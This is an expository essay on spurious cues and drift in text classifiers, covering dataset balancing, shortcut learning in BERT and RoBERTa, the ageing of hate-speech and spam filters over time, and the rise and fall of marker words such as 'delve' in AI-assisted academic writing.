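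He also suggests that some correlations should last longer than others, because how often people use words together changes more readily than what the words mean. Another group of diners might prefer sushi, which would make α negative, but they would still use "delicious" as praise. Under natural drift, a cue like "pizza" should therefore fail sooner than one like "delicious".

Eisenstein describes the sentiment as counterfactually invariant to the dish, a term he takes from Veitch and colleagues (2021). A classifier f has this property if

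f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for any two values z and z′ of an irrelevant feature, where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the value z. A developer can check part of this by replacing one director's name with another and seeing whether the prediction changes. But a person reviewing another director's film would probably have changed more than the name, and nobody can observe the review they would have written.

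Ordinary data can still provide indirect evidence, but what to look for depends on how the label arose. With spam, the label comes before the wording, so an invariant filter's scores should be unrelated to the irrelevant feature within spam and within legitimate mail. When readers assign the label after reading a text, and a common cause explains the correlation between feature and label, the scores should be unrelated to the feature in the data as a whole. Enforcing the wrong condition may make the classifier discard useful information.

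### The limits of balancing a dataset

If a word predicts a label too well, a developer can add or remove examples until it no longer does. But removing examples can create a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly under the other two labels. They thought balancing cues across the labels would be better.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation without destroying what a model needs to learn. One of their examples has four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the word pairs, and it will then wrongly label "not very good" positive because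 it contains "very good".

The developer could balance the pairs as well, but each phrase would then have to appear equally often with both labels, and a classifier could learn nothing from the data. The same is true of longer texts if a developer balances every combination of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some amount of balancing between these extremes would be useful.

They also think that models need some of these correlations. A reader who learns that someone received a gift will assume the person was pleased, unless the text suggests otherwise. Removing such assumptions from the data would make a model worse at handling texts that leave things unsaid, as most do. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which can harm people. For other cases, they recommend training on more examples of negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, and letting a model decline to answer.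 In one test, a model labelled a sentence about a surprising film positive with 99.99 per cent confidence, although the writer could equally have been disappointed.

Partial balancing can still be worthwhile. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that, in earlier research, had produced models that worked better on new data. The subset had far fewer artefacts than a random sample of the same size.

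### Three properties of a cue

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three questions about a cue: whether it predicts the label, whether it helps make the label true, and whether a writer can easily change it without giving up the purpose of the text.

| Cue | Predicts the label | Helps make the label true | Cheap to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good word added to spam | Yes | No | Yes |
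| A group's name in a comment about belonging to that group | Yes | No | No |
| A slur in an abusive post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A phone number for placing orders in an advertisement | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company's name used as code for a slur | Barely | Yes | Yes |

The good word is the standard example of a spurious cue that an adversary can exploit. The group's name is equally spurious, but relying on it harms honest writers, who can't avoid the word without changing the subject or using a code that some readers won't understand. A toxicity classifier can therefore keep flagging their comments even if nobody is trying to evade it.

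A slur is a genuine cue because it is part of what makes many posts abusive, so a developer who removed every spurious correlation from a classifier would rightly leave the slur's weight alone. But users can replace the slur with a coded word, as those on 4chan did in 2016, and the post remains just as hateful to anyone who knows the code. Removing spurious correlations therefore protects a classifier against changes in irrelevant words, but it does not by itself stop an adversary, who can change any word that has a substitute.

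The phone number is more useful to a filter because the sender needs it, so Hardt and colleagues' model penalized the sender for removing it.

The company's name, like "wasn't" in Eisenstein's grammar, has almost no correlation with abuse across posts, even though the insult in a particular post can depend entirely on it. A method that looks for suspicious correlations therefore won't find it.

### Do neural networks still use these shortcuts?

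Most of the early examples came from classifiers that add up word weights. Since about 2018, developers have more often fine-tuned a neural language model, which means taking a model already trained on large amounts of text and training it further on labelled examples. Such a model can use context, but it can also learn spurious cues during fine-tuning.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) shows how fine-tuning can teach RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, a spurious link between a word and a label. The experimenters chose Amazon reviews so that "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". Accuracy was 95.7 per cent on reviews with the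 same pattern but 53.3 per cent, little better than guessing, on reviews without it. Penalising changes to the original model raised the second figure to 91.3 per cent.

The experimenters had created that correlation deliberately, but they found similar changes in ordinary toxicity data, where "Canada" moved from near the names of other countries to near insults.

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this by editing texts to remove a cue while keeping the correct label, then measuring how the prediction changed. Of ten cues that correlated with labels in MultiNLI, the older language model BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither used one of the most strongly correlated cues, even though the odds of its label were ten times higher when it was present. In film reviews, none of the cues they tested, including sentiment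 words, was a shortcut. BERT's predictions barely changed when an edit removed a sentiment word but preserved the review's opinion.

Identity terms still affected both models' toxicity predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava divided comments into sixteen groups by label and the identity mentioned. BERT labelled 92.6 per cent of all comments correctly, but only 59 per cent in its worst group. RoBERTa, which had used fewer shortcuts in MultiNLI, labelled only 56 per cent correctly in its worst group. Retraining each model's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to about 72 per cent for both and lowered BERT's overall accuracy by less than two points.

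Correcting for identity terms can also make a classifier miss abuse. Using another correction method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their own list of cues, which were mostly identity terms, with a simpler list of insults. For all eight identities, correcting with their own list made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Identity terms are spurious cues, but they often appear in abuse aimed at a group.

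Grunenwald and colleagues tested an alternative that doesn't require identifying the spurious cue. They added one actor's name mostly to positive film reviews and another's mostly to negative ones, then trained a classifier on top of a small version of BERT. It correctly labelled 76 per cent of unaltered reviews, 87 per cent of reviews whose added name matched the label and 57 per cent of those whose added name didn't. They then split the training data into two groups, one in which the names always matched the labels and one in which they matched 85 per cent of the time, and penalised the classifier for relying on relationships that differed between the groups. This narrowed the gap to 73 against 67 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 72 per cent.

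This method works only if the cue's reliability already varies in the training data. A good word that spammers had not yet discovered might be equally reliable in all past mail, so the method would treat it as trustworthy.

Large language models, which can classify text from written instructions without fine-tuning, have similar weaknesses. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven of them on comments that people had judged harmless. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive words than of those without, though larger models generally made fewer such errors than smaller ones from the same group.

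About half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words. When Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine who might have written a comment and why, the models more often described scenarios about politics, conspiracy theories or arguments for the wrongly flagged comments. Adding a topic to the start of a comment also changed how often models flagged it. Balancing individual words would not remove such associations between topics and labels.

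When the context makes the meaning clear, newer systems can wrongly flag far fewer harmless questions than systems that rely mainly on single words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4 per cent on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how not to "bomb" a school test.

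Reclaimed slurs are harder, because members of a group may use a word with pride that others use to insult them. When they do, the slur is no reason to label the post abusive. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts with three such slurs. Members of the groups concerned had labelled the posts. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with these annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

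All eight were based on models from 2024 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better. But the annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system often can't tell from the post.

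## 2018–2026: measuring how classifiers age

The correct label for a word can change over time, as when a slur is reclaimed. Researchers measure how much such changes hurt a classifier by training it on text from one period and testing it on text from another.

### Splitting the data by date

Random splits into training and test texts, including those used in cross-validation, hide a classifier's ageing because both sets come from the same period. Suppose that 90 per cent of the messages containing a certain word are spam in one year and 50 per cent in the next, with equally many such messages in each year. After a random split, the figure is about 70 per cent in both the training data and the test data. A filter that marks these messages as spam is right about 70 per cent of the time in both sets, so the result shows no decline. If the developer instead trains the filter on the first year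 and tests it on the second, its accuracy on these messages falls from 90 per cent in training to 50 per cent in the test.

Words in the news can come and go faster than that. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tracked part of the surname of Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the US Supreme Court, in monthly samples of 5,000 Reddit comments. It never occurred in a name in 2017, but it appeared in 107 comments in September 2018. After December 2018, it appeared in no more than nine comments a month.

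Splitting texts by date can reveal a fall in accuracy without explaining it, since the later texts may simply be harder to classify. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the test texts the same and changing the age of the training texts, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the training data.

### Early results

The first of these studies was Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's master's thesis, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018), supervised by Daniel Lowd. The thesis trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter for 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, while those for 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed fairly accurate across all years. But the archive held much less spam from 2000, so that filter may have failed for lack of training data. Every year's filter also used the same legitimate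 mail, about 19,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The filters could therefore do well by recognising Enron's mail, and "Dave" and "Daren" were among the strongest signs of a legitimate message.

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on texts from different periods and kept the test texts fixed. They did this for eight tasks. In predicting a US politician's party from a single tweet, training data five years out of date could lower the F1 score by as much as 40 points on a 100-point scale. In predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, the loss was about 1 point. They also fitted a line to the losses and found an average decline of 7.72 points a year for the tweets and 0.26 for the reviews.

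The contrast fits Eisenstein's suggestion that topics change faster than the meanings of words. Politicians tweet about whatever is in the news, while "delicious" was praise in both 2013 and 2019. Part of the decline for tweets may simply reflect a change in how much each party tweeted. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a model trained on old tweets also learned the wrong proportions for newer ones.

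Röttger and Pierrehumbert ruled out that cause by sampling equal numbers of comments from five political forums in each of 36 months. They trained a version of BERT on each month's comments to guess which forum a comment came from. They compared each version with a control trained on the same number of comments drawn from all 36 months. Versions tested on comments from their own month beat the control by 5.09 per cent on average. The April 2017 version beat the control by 6.8 per cent on comments from that month but did 8.3 per cent worse than the control on comments from December 2019.

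They also tried to keep BERT up to date without new labels by training it further on each month's unlabelled news comments. It got better at predicting missing words, especially names in the news, but no better at telling the forums apart than when it was trained on news comments from all months. Most of the names it had learned to predict appeared in several forums at once, so they did little to identify which forum a comment came from. A word's frequency can therefore change a great deal without weakening the classifier. Luu and colleagues likewise found that extra unlabelled text from the right year helped much less than labelled text.

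### What F1 measures, and how it can mislead

Most of these studies report F1, the combined measure of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1, but if a tenth of the posts are hateful, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the harmless posts, and the average of the two scores is called macro F1.

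Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, depends on how many such posts there are to find. F1 can therefore fall when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier treats each kind of post exactly as before. This matters for the best-known early study of hate speech over time. Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on tweets about immigrants and minorities from 2015 to 2017. They then tested it on six later months:

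| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets that were hateful | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| Recall | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| F1 | 0.557 | 0.330 |

Florio and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to changes in language and topic, and partly to the lower share of hateful tweets. The lower share alone could account for all of it. The September figures imply that AlBERTo wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of harmless tweets. If that rate and its recall had stayed the same in February, when there were more than ten harmless tweets for each hateful one, its precision would have been 0.23 and its F1 0.32, close to the 0.33 it actually scored.

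Another part of the study gives better evidence of ageing because it kept the test tweets the same. On the February tweets, AlBERTo had a macro F1 of 0.587 after training on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, and 0.679 after training on about 10,000 from the five months before the test. The proportion of hateful tweets was similar in the two training sets. The comparison is still flawed because Twitter's software had cut the older tweets off at 140 characters and supplied the newer ones in full.

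### Twenty models and six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, of 20 models, including general language models such as GPT-4o, classifiers made for hate speech, and Google's Perspective. The test used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a collection that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues gathered in Singapore and described in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (2023).

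GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at 0.74. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts, and many improved on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models miss newer associations because they rely on older ones, which have more evidence in the training data. Their example is "gammon", a word for a cut of ham that became a political insult in Britain.

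Old training data cannot fully explain the fall in F1. GPT-4o's data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, and every model with a known cutoff had data running to 2021 or later. In the earlier studies the test texts were newer than the labelled training texts, but here the models' training data could already have included the events and words of 2022. The later posts may have been harder to classify, or F1 may have fallen for the same reason as in the Italian study.

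The published scores make it possible to check the second explanation. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful in any year. For such a model, recall on harmless posts is 1 and precision equals p, the share of posts that are harmless, so

F1 on harmless posts = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that gave the same answer every time raised its score from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. Given the formula for the score, the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50 to about 29 per cent.

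With those shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores imply that it caught about 81 per cent of hateful posts in both years, and that the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31 to 36 per cent. If that error rate had not changed, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped to 0.63. Most of the fall from 0.76 to 0.60 therefore reflects the change in the mix of posts rather than the higher error rate. The estimate is rough because there were only about 500 posts a year on average.

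### New words in old sentences

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* used 341 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or phrase that became current between 2020 and 2023. Some of these terms were new expressions, such as "long covid", some were built from existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and others were old words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for cars with petrol or diesel engines. The new term doesn't change whether the sentence is hateful, so a counterfactually invariant classifier would give both versions the same label.

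Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10 per cent of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large was the worst, at 16 per cent. GPT-4o changed its label on 9 per cent and Perspective on 3 per cent, and Perspective also had the highest macro F1 on these sentences. A few models never changed their label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one.

Labels changed about as often for words from 2020 as for words from 2022, and GPT-4o's training data postdated nearly all of these words. Unfamiliarity is therefore only one possible cause. Each pair compared an ordinary word with a new one, with no third version using another ordinary word. Some models might have changed their labels just as often after any substitution.

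### Do fixed benchmarks pick the wrong models?

Developers often check a model for hate-speech errors with a fixed benchmark, a test set that stays the same for years. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings on four such benchmarks with their rankings on the Reddit posts. They reported rank correlations between −0.28 and −0.15, on a scale from 1 (identical rankings) to −1 (reversed rankings), and concluded that fixed benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance over time.

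With only 20 models, such estimates are imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for HateCheck, one of the four benchmarks, runs from −0.59 to 0.13, and the intervals for the other three also include zero. In the experiment with new words, all four intervals include zero.

The correlations also don't match the paper's own tables of scores. Ranking the 20 models by their average score on the Reddit posts and by their score on each benchmark gives correlations between 0.66 and 0.75, so models that did well on a fixed benchmark usually did well on the dated posts too. For example, three models that labelled almost every Reddit post harmless finished in the bottom four on those posts and in the bottom three on HateCheck. The negative figures are probably a calculation error.

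A fixed benchmark can show which of several models is better, but it can't show how a model ages, because its texts never change. A model's score will stay the same however much language use changes elsewhere.

### Does adversarial training help over time?

Adversarial training expands a classifier's training data with texts that fooled it. Lowd and Meek retrained their filters this way on padded spam. *Hatevolution* included four versions of RoBERTa from a project in which people wrote new posts to fool the model over several rounds. Each version was trained on one more round of posts than the one before.

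The extra rounds raised the models' macro F1 on HateCheck from 0.62 for the first version to 0.95 for the fourth. On the Reddit posts, the four versions averaged 0.60, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. The later versions also changed their labels more often when a sentence contained a new word. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that posts written to fool a model may differ too much from what people ordinarily write.

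In *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, Omar and Mohaisen (2022) attacked three classifiers with software that replaces important words with similar ones until the label changes. After adversarial training on a collection of tweets labelled for irony, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 13 to 78 per cent, but it was only 22 per cent under attack on a collection labelled for hate speech. Omar and Mohaisen used the change of collection as a stand-in for time, without comparing texts by date, and describe the result as a loss of robustness over time. Irony and hate speech are also different things to detect, so the result mostly shows that protection learned on one task carries over poorly to another.

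In Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's thesis, which had a more favourable result, a simulated spammer attacked nine batches of mail in turn, and the filter retrained between attacks. When the spammer removed spam cues, the filters that had kept all the earlier altered messages did best. But the spammer followed the same strategy in every round, and the penalties for its changes were random numbers. Adversarial training seems to help against repeats of the same attack, but there is little sign that it prepares a classifier for ordinary changes in language.

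### How words become hateful

In November 2026, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues published a lexicon in *HALTT* of English words that have gained a hateful meaning while keeping an ordinary one. They narrowed 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words to 19. For each word, the lexicon gives the neutral and hateful senses, along with counts of the word in US newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

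A word that gains an abusive meaning but keeps its harmless one is hard for a frequency-based classifier to handle. Like the company names that 4chan users turned into code, it may stay common in harmless text, so its weight is weak evidence about any one post. Most static lists of abusive words don't separate the two meanings, and a filter that uses such a list will flag people who mean the word literally.

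All 19 words moved from neutral to hateful, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their sources. Newspapers rarely printed slurs, and most of the modern posts came from extremist forums, so words that moved the other way, such as reclaimed slurs, would have been hard to find. The choice of words is also somewhat unstable, since lists from repeated runs of the same language model overlapped by only about 20 per cent. Two models judged each candidate word twice, first as a linguist of the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. Franzese and colleagues combined ten runs from each model, kept the words that both models had found and checked them by hand.

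They suggest using the lexicon to test moderation systems but have not yet tested any classifier with it. The lexicon also can't show why a word changed. Its sources leave out the years from 1965 to 2000, so they can't date a change within that period. Most of the earlier history of these words had nothing to do with automated moderation.

### Telling drift from attack

Word counts alone can't separate natural drift from adversarial shift, and neither can an automatic drift monitor. Three further kinds of evidence can help.

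One clue to whether a change is adversarial is whether the wording changes in both classes or only one. An election may bring a politician's name into hateful and harmless posts alike, so the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes, and therefore its correct weight, hardly changes. When spammers adopt a good word, it becomes more common only in spam. Sethi and Kantardzic treat such one-sided change as a mark of adversarial shift, but it isn't proof. The advertisements for playing cards that Fawcett saw in 2003 also changed the wording of spam alone, but for commercial reasons. On TikTok, people posting harmless videos changed their wording because of moderation, so a classifier can cause changes in both classes.

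The timing of a change is stronger evidence, especially if there is a comparison group. Stewart and colleagues knew the date of Instagram's ban and could compare Instagram with Twitter, which had no ban. For email, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda describes a 2010 study by Guerra and colleagues that ran spam through successive releases of SpamAssassin. Release dates let researchers check whether spammers dropped a feature soon after the filter began to penalise it.

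Checking whether the changes fall on the words with the largest weights can also help distinguish evasion from ordinary drift. Someone trying to get past a filter gains most by changing those words, whereas a news event affects words regardless of their weight. But large weights tend to shrink anyway, because some are large by chance and others come from a single campaign that soon ends. A drop in the largest weights is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless similar words kept their weight where the filter was not in use.

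Few of the ageing studies could apply these checks:

| Study | Did both classes change? | Did the change follow a filter update? | Did it fall on heavily weighted words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda | Could not tell, because the legitimate mail never changed | Had no update dates | Tracked the top cues, with nothing to compare them with |
| Florio and colleagues | Could check, with labelled tweets for each month | Had no update dates | Could check with their simpler, linear classifier |
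| Röttger and Pierrehumbert | Could check across five forums | No filter for writers to avoid | Partly: most of the names in the news did not distinguish the forums |
| Luu and colleagues | Could check, with dated texts for each label | No filter for writers to avoid | Did not examine |
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | Could check, with labelled posts for each year | Had no update dates | Did not examine |
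| Franzese and colleagues | Could not tell, because they compared meanings and not classes | Had no update dates | Tested no classifier |

The studies of political text are still a useful baseline because they show that accuracy can fall steeply without an attack. Politicians had no reason to hide their party from GPT-2, and Reddit users were not trying to disguise which forum they were writing in. The losses, including the 40 points for politicians' tweets, came from natural drift and changing proportions of labels.

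The cause is harder to establish for hate speech. Florio and colleagues' project mapped hateful tweets but didn't remove them, so its classifier gave people little reason to change their wording. But Twitter and Reddit also moderated posts, and none of the ageing studies recorded when that moderation changed or used an adaptive test, in which writers see a classifier's verdict and revise their text. The companies that run these services know when they updated their filters and which words carried the most weight, so they could make these checks with data that outside researchers rarely have.

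## 2023–2026: the words that marked AI-written text, and their retreat

The vocabulary of AI-written text is useful for studying how cues fail, because researchers know roughly when the cues appeared and when the public learned about them. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year, certain words became much more common in research papers, and in March and April 2024 researchers published lists of the most conspicuous ones. Some of those words then became less common.

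A marker word is a word that language models use much more often than people do. "Delve" is the best-known example. Researchers use marker words to estimate how much of a large collection of texts involved AI. Many readers also use them to judge whether a machine wrote a particular text, though the words are much less suited to that.

### Comparing word counts with a forecast

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found marker words without collecting any text known to come from AI. They counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word. They then compared the word's frequency f in 2024 with a forecast from the last two years before language models could have had much effect:

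expected f(2024) = f(2022) + 2 × max( f(2022) − f(2021), 0 )

If a word rose from 1.0 per cent of abstracts in 2021 to 1.1 per cent in 2022, the formula extends that rise for two more years, to 1.3 per cent in 2024. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which makes the forecast cautious.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was smaller, but it appeared in an extra 5.2 per cent of all abstracts.

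Most of the words that surged before 2024 were nouns like "ebola", "zika" and "covid", which became common when researchers began to study those diseases. In 2024, 379 of the 454 words with unusually high frequencies were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic would not explain the sudden rise of words like "underscores".

Other researchers had asked a language model to write or revise papers, measured which words it preferred, and used those words to estimate how many papers involved a language model. These estimates depend on which model the researchers choose and what they ask it to do. For the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, one such study estimated that 35 per cent involved a language model, and another estimated 18 per cent.

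### From word counts to a share of papers

The extra abstracts with "potential" imply that at least 5.2 per cent of the 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model, if nothing else made the word more popular. Kobak and colleagues got higher figures by counting abstracts containing at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 per cent, and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4 per cent. They reported the average, 13.5 per cent, as a lower bound, because a model can revise an abstract without adding any of these words.

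Two of the same researchers later improved the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that a word's overall frequency q is a mixture:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

Here β is the share of papers written with a model's help, h is the word's frequency in papers written without it, and m is its frequency in papers written with it. The forecast supplies h, but nobody can observe m directly. Since m can't exceed 1,

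β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, against a forecast of 33 per cent. The older method would put AI use at 17 per cent or more. The new formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, or at least 25 per cent, because a third of the abstracts that a model revised would have contained "these" anyway.

Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for a group of words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one, which brings m close to 1 and turns the lower bound into an estimate. In simulations with known answers, the method was never wrong by more than two percentage points. Using the full texts of open-access biomedical papers, it estimated that 52 per cent were AI-assisted in 2024 and 89 per cent in December 2025. Using abstracts alone, the estimates were 31 and 68 per cent.

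A paper counts towards the 89 per cent if a model helped with any part of it, even if only to correct the English. The estimate also relies on a forecast based on data from 2018 to 2022, which becomes less certain each year. The estimate is too high if people have picked up marker words from AI text, and too low if they have learned to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than that of direct AI editing, and point out that more than 70 per cent of researchers in a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using AI to help them write.

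### Why the estimate can't settle one case

Of every 100 abstracts from December 2025, 50 contained "these", and about 33 would have contained it without language models. The other 17 are good evidence that some authors used AI, but we can't tell from the word counts which 17 they are. Kobak and colleagues say their method cannot identify individual abstracts.

The word "these" is weak evidence that a particular abstract involved AI. If 68 per cent of abstracts did, the mixture formula implies that "these" appeared in about 58 per cent of those abstracts, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, finding the word in an abstract therefore raises the probability of AI use from 68 to 79 per cent. Its log-odds weight, the measure used in spam filters, is only 0.56.

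Rarer markers were stronger evidence of AI use for a time. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, so about 96 per cent of the abstracts containing it would not have done so without language models. But most AI-assisted abstracts didn't contain the word, and the 96 per cent figure applies only to 2024 and is an average that includes authors who had used the word for years.

Another problem is that estimated rates of AI use differ between groups of authors. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85 per cent of 2025 papers from South Korea and 28 per cent of those from the UK involved AI. An editor who used these figures to judge a submission would suspect a Korean author before reading the paper. Kobak and colleagues, who had found a similar gap, suggest that native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and removing its unnatural phrases.

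### "Delve" starts to disappear

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked monthly word frequencies in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on arXiv, an online research repository, between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words that researchers had publicised in March and April 2024 became less common from April onwards. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had identified both as words that ChatGPT favoured.

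Geng and Trotta think that authors noticed the publicity and began to remove the best-known words, or to choose AI output without them. "Significant" had always been common in research papers, so it didn't look suspicious, and the paper that identified it had received fewer citations than those about the rarer words. An earlier study had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, and that a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts.

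The timing counts against GPT-4o as the cause, but a less conspicuous update to ChatGPT in the preceding months could have had the same effect. The comparison between words is also imperfect because the publicised words were rare and distinctive, while "significant" was common. Their frequencies might have changed differently even without publicity.

Authors could have reduced their use of marker words without giving up AI. When Geng and Trotta asked a small version of GPT-4o to revise abstracts while avoiding four of these words, it used them less often but didn't stop entirely.

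### Did authors change, or did the models?

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) favour the other explanation in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a September 2026 study of all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Of 17 marker words from a published list, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, compared with 2021 and 2022. Five ordinary connecting words, used as a control, stayed level or declined. By 2026, only six of the 17 were still at more than double their earlier frequency.

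| Uses per 10,000 words at CHI | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Delve" was nearly as common in 2024 papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did, so the rise did not come from papers that quoted AI output.

Kosch and colleagues call it a "plausible explanation" that newer models stopped producing some of the words while authors went on using AI, but they did not test the output of any model version. They doubt that authors avoided the words, because only some declined. But a partial decline would also follow from Geng and Trotta's account, since authors would avoid only the words they recognised.

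Two of their other results support their explanation better. "Underscore" was also a widely known marker, but its use kept rising. Dashes, which many readers also take as a sign of AI, rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. Authors carefully removing signs of AI would probably have cut some of these dashes and uses of "underscore". But the rise in dashes appears in only one year's papers, and authors may find "underscore" less odd than "delve".

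Both explanations could be right, since authors may have started the decline in 2024 and newer models may have completed it. The monthly arXiv data show when the decline began but stop in December 2024. CHI papers appear once a year, months after their authors submit them, so they show that "delve" had returned to its old level by 2026 but not exactly when its use began to fall.

The following data would help to separate the two causes:

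| Data | If authors removed the words | If models stopped producing them |
|---|---|---|
| The same drafts, revised by older and newer versions of a model | Both versions add the words equally often | The newer version adds them less often |
| AI output saved alongside the final paper | The words are in the output but not in the paper | The words are already missing from the output |
| Records of which version each author used, and when | The words decline among authors who kept the same version | The words decline when authors switch versions |

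Researchers could also compare publicised marker words with unpublicised ones that had been equally rare and risen equally fast. That would serve the same purpose as comparing Instagram with Twitter after the hashtag ban.

The decline of words such as "delve" might not fit neatly into either natural drift or adversarial shift. When authors delete "delve" to avoid suspicion, the change is adversarial shift because they are reacting to a cue. A developer who trains a model to avoid the word because readers complain about it is also reacting to the cue. But if the word disappeared as a side effect of training for some other purpose, the change would be natural drift.

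Average word length in the CHI papers barely moved between 1982 and 2020, but it began to rise in about 2022, in papers submitted before ChatGPT existed. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change in style that was already under way. If biomedical writing changed in the same way, the straight-line forecasts behind these estimates could attribute some of that change to AI, though this would not explain a word that becomes 28 times as common as expected.

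### A rise on some Stack Exchange sites and not others

Marker words also behave differently from one community to another. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) covers 3.8 million answers posted from January 2019 to March 2024 on 170 sites in a network where volunteers answer questions. Liu left out Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, because it was big enough to dominate the results. Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot's release, and many of the other sites later announced similar rules.

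Liu took 56 marker words from earlier studies before looking at any of the answers. From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14 per cent more common than their earlier trend predicted. To check whether this was unusual, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and the largest rise in any list was about 7 per cent.

This 14 per cent means that about seven of every eight appearances of a marker word in answers would have been expected anyway. A moderator who deleted answers for containing one of these words would mostly have deleted answers with no sign of AI use. The figure is not an estimate of how many answers involved AI.

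The rise also varied widely between sites. Liu compared 15 characteristics that the sites had before ChatGPT's release, and the best predictor of the rise was how often people edited an answer within 30 days of posting it. On the third of sites with the least editing, marker words rose by about 29 per cent relative to the ordinary words. They rose by about 8 per cent on the middle third and did not change on the third with the most editing.

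The same pattern appeared among answers that nobody had edited, which suggests that it did not arise from editors removing the AI vocabulary. It depended on how often authors revised their own answers, and corrections by other users made little difference. People who habitually revise their answers may have had less use for AI. Alternatively, the lightly edited sites, many of which were small forums about particular products, may have attracted questions that ChatGPT could answer easily. Liu had no data on who used AI, so could not decide between these explanations.

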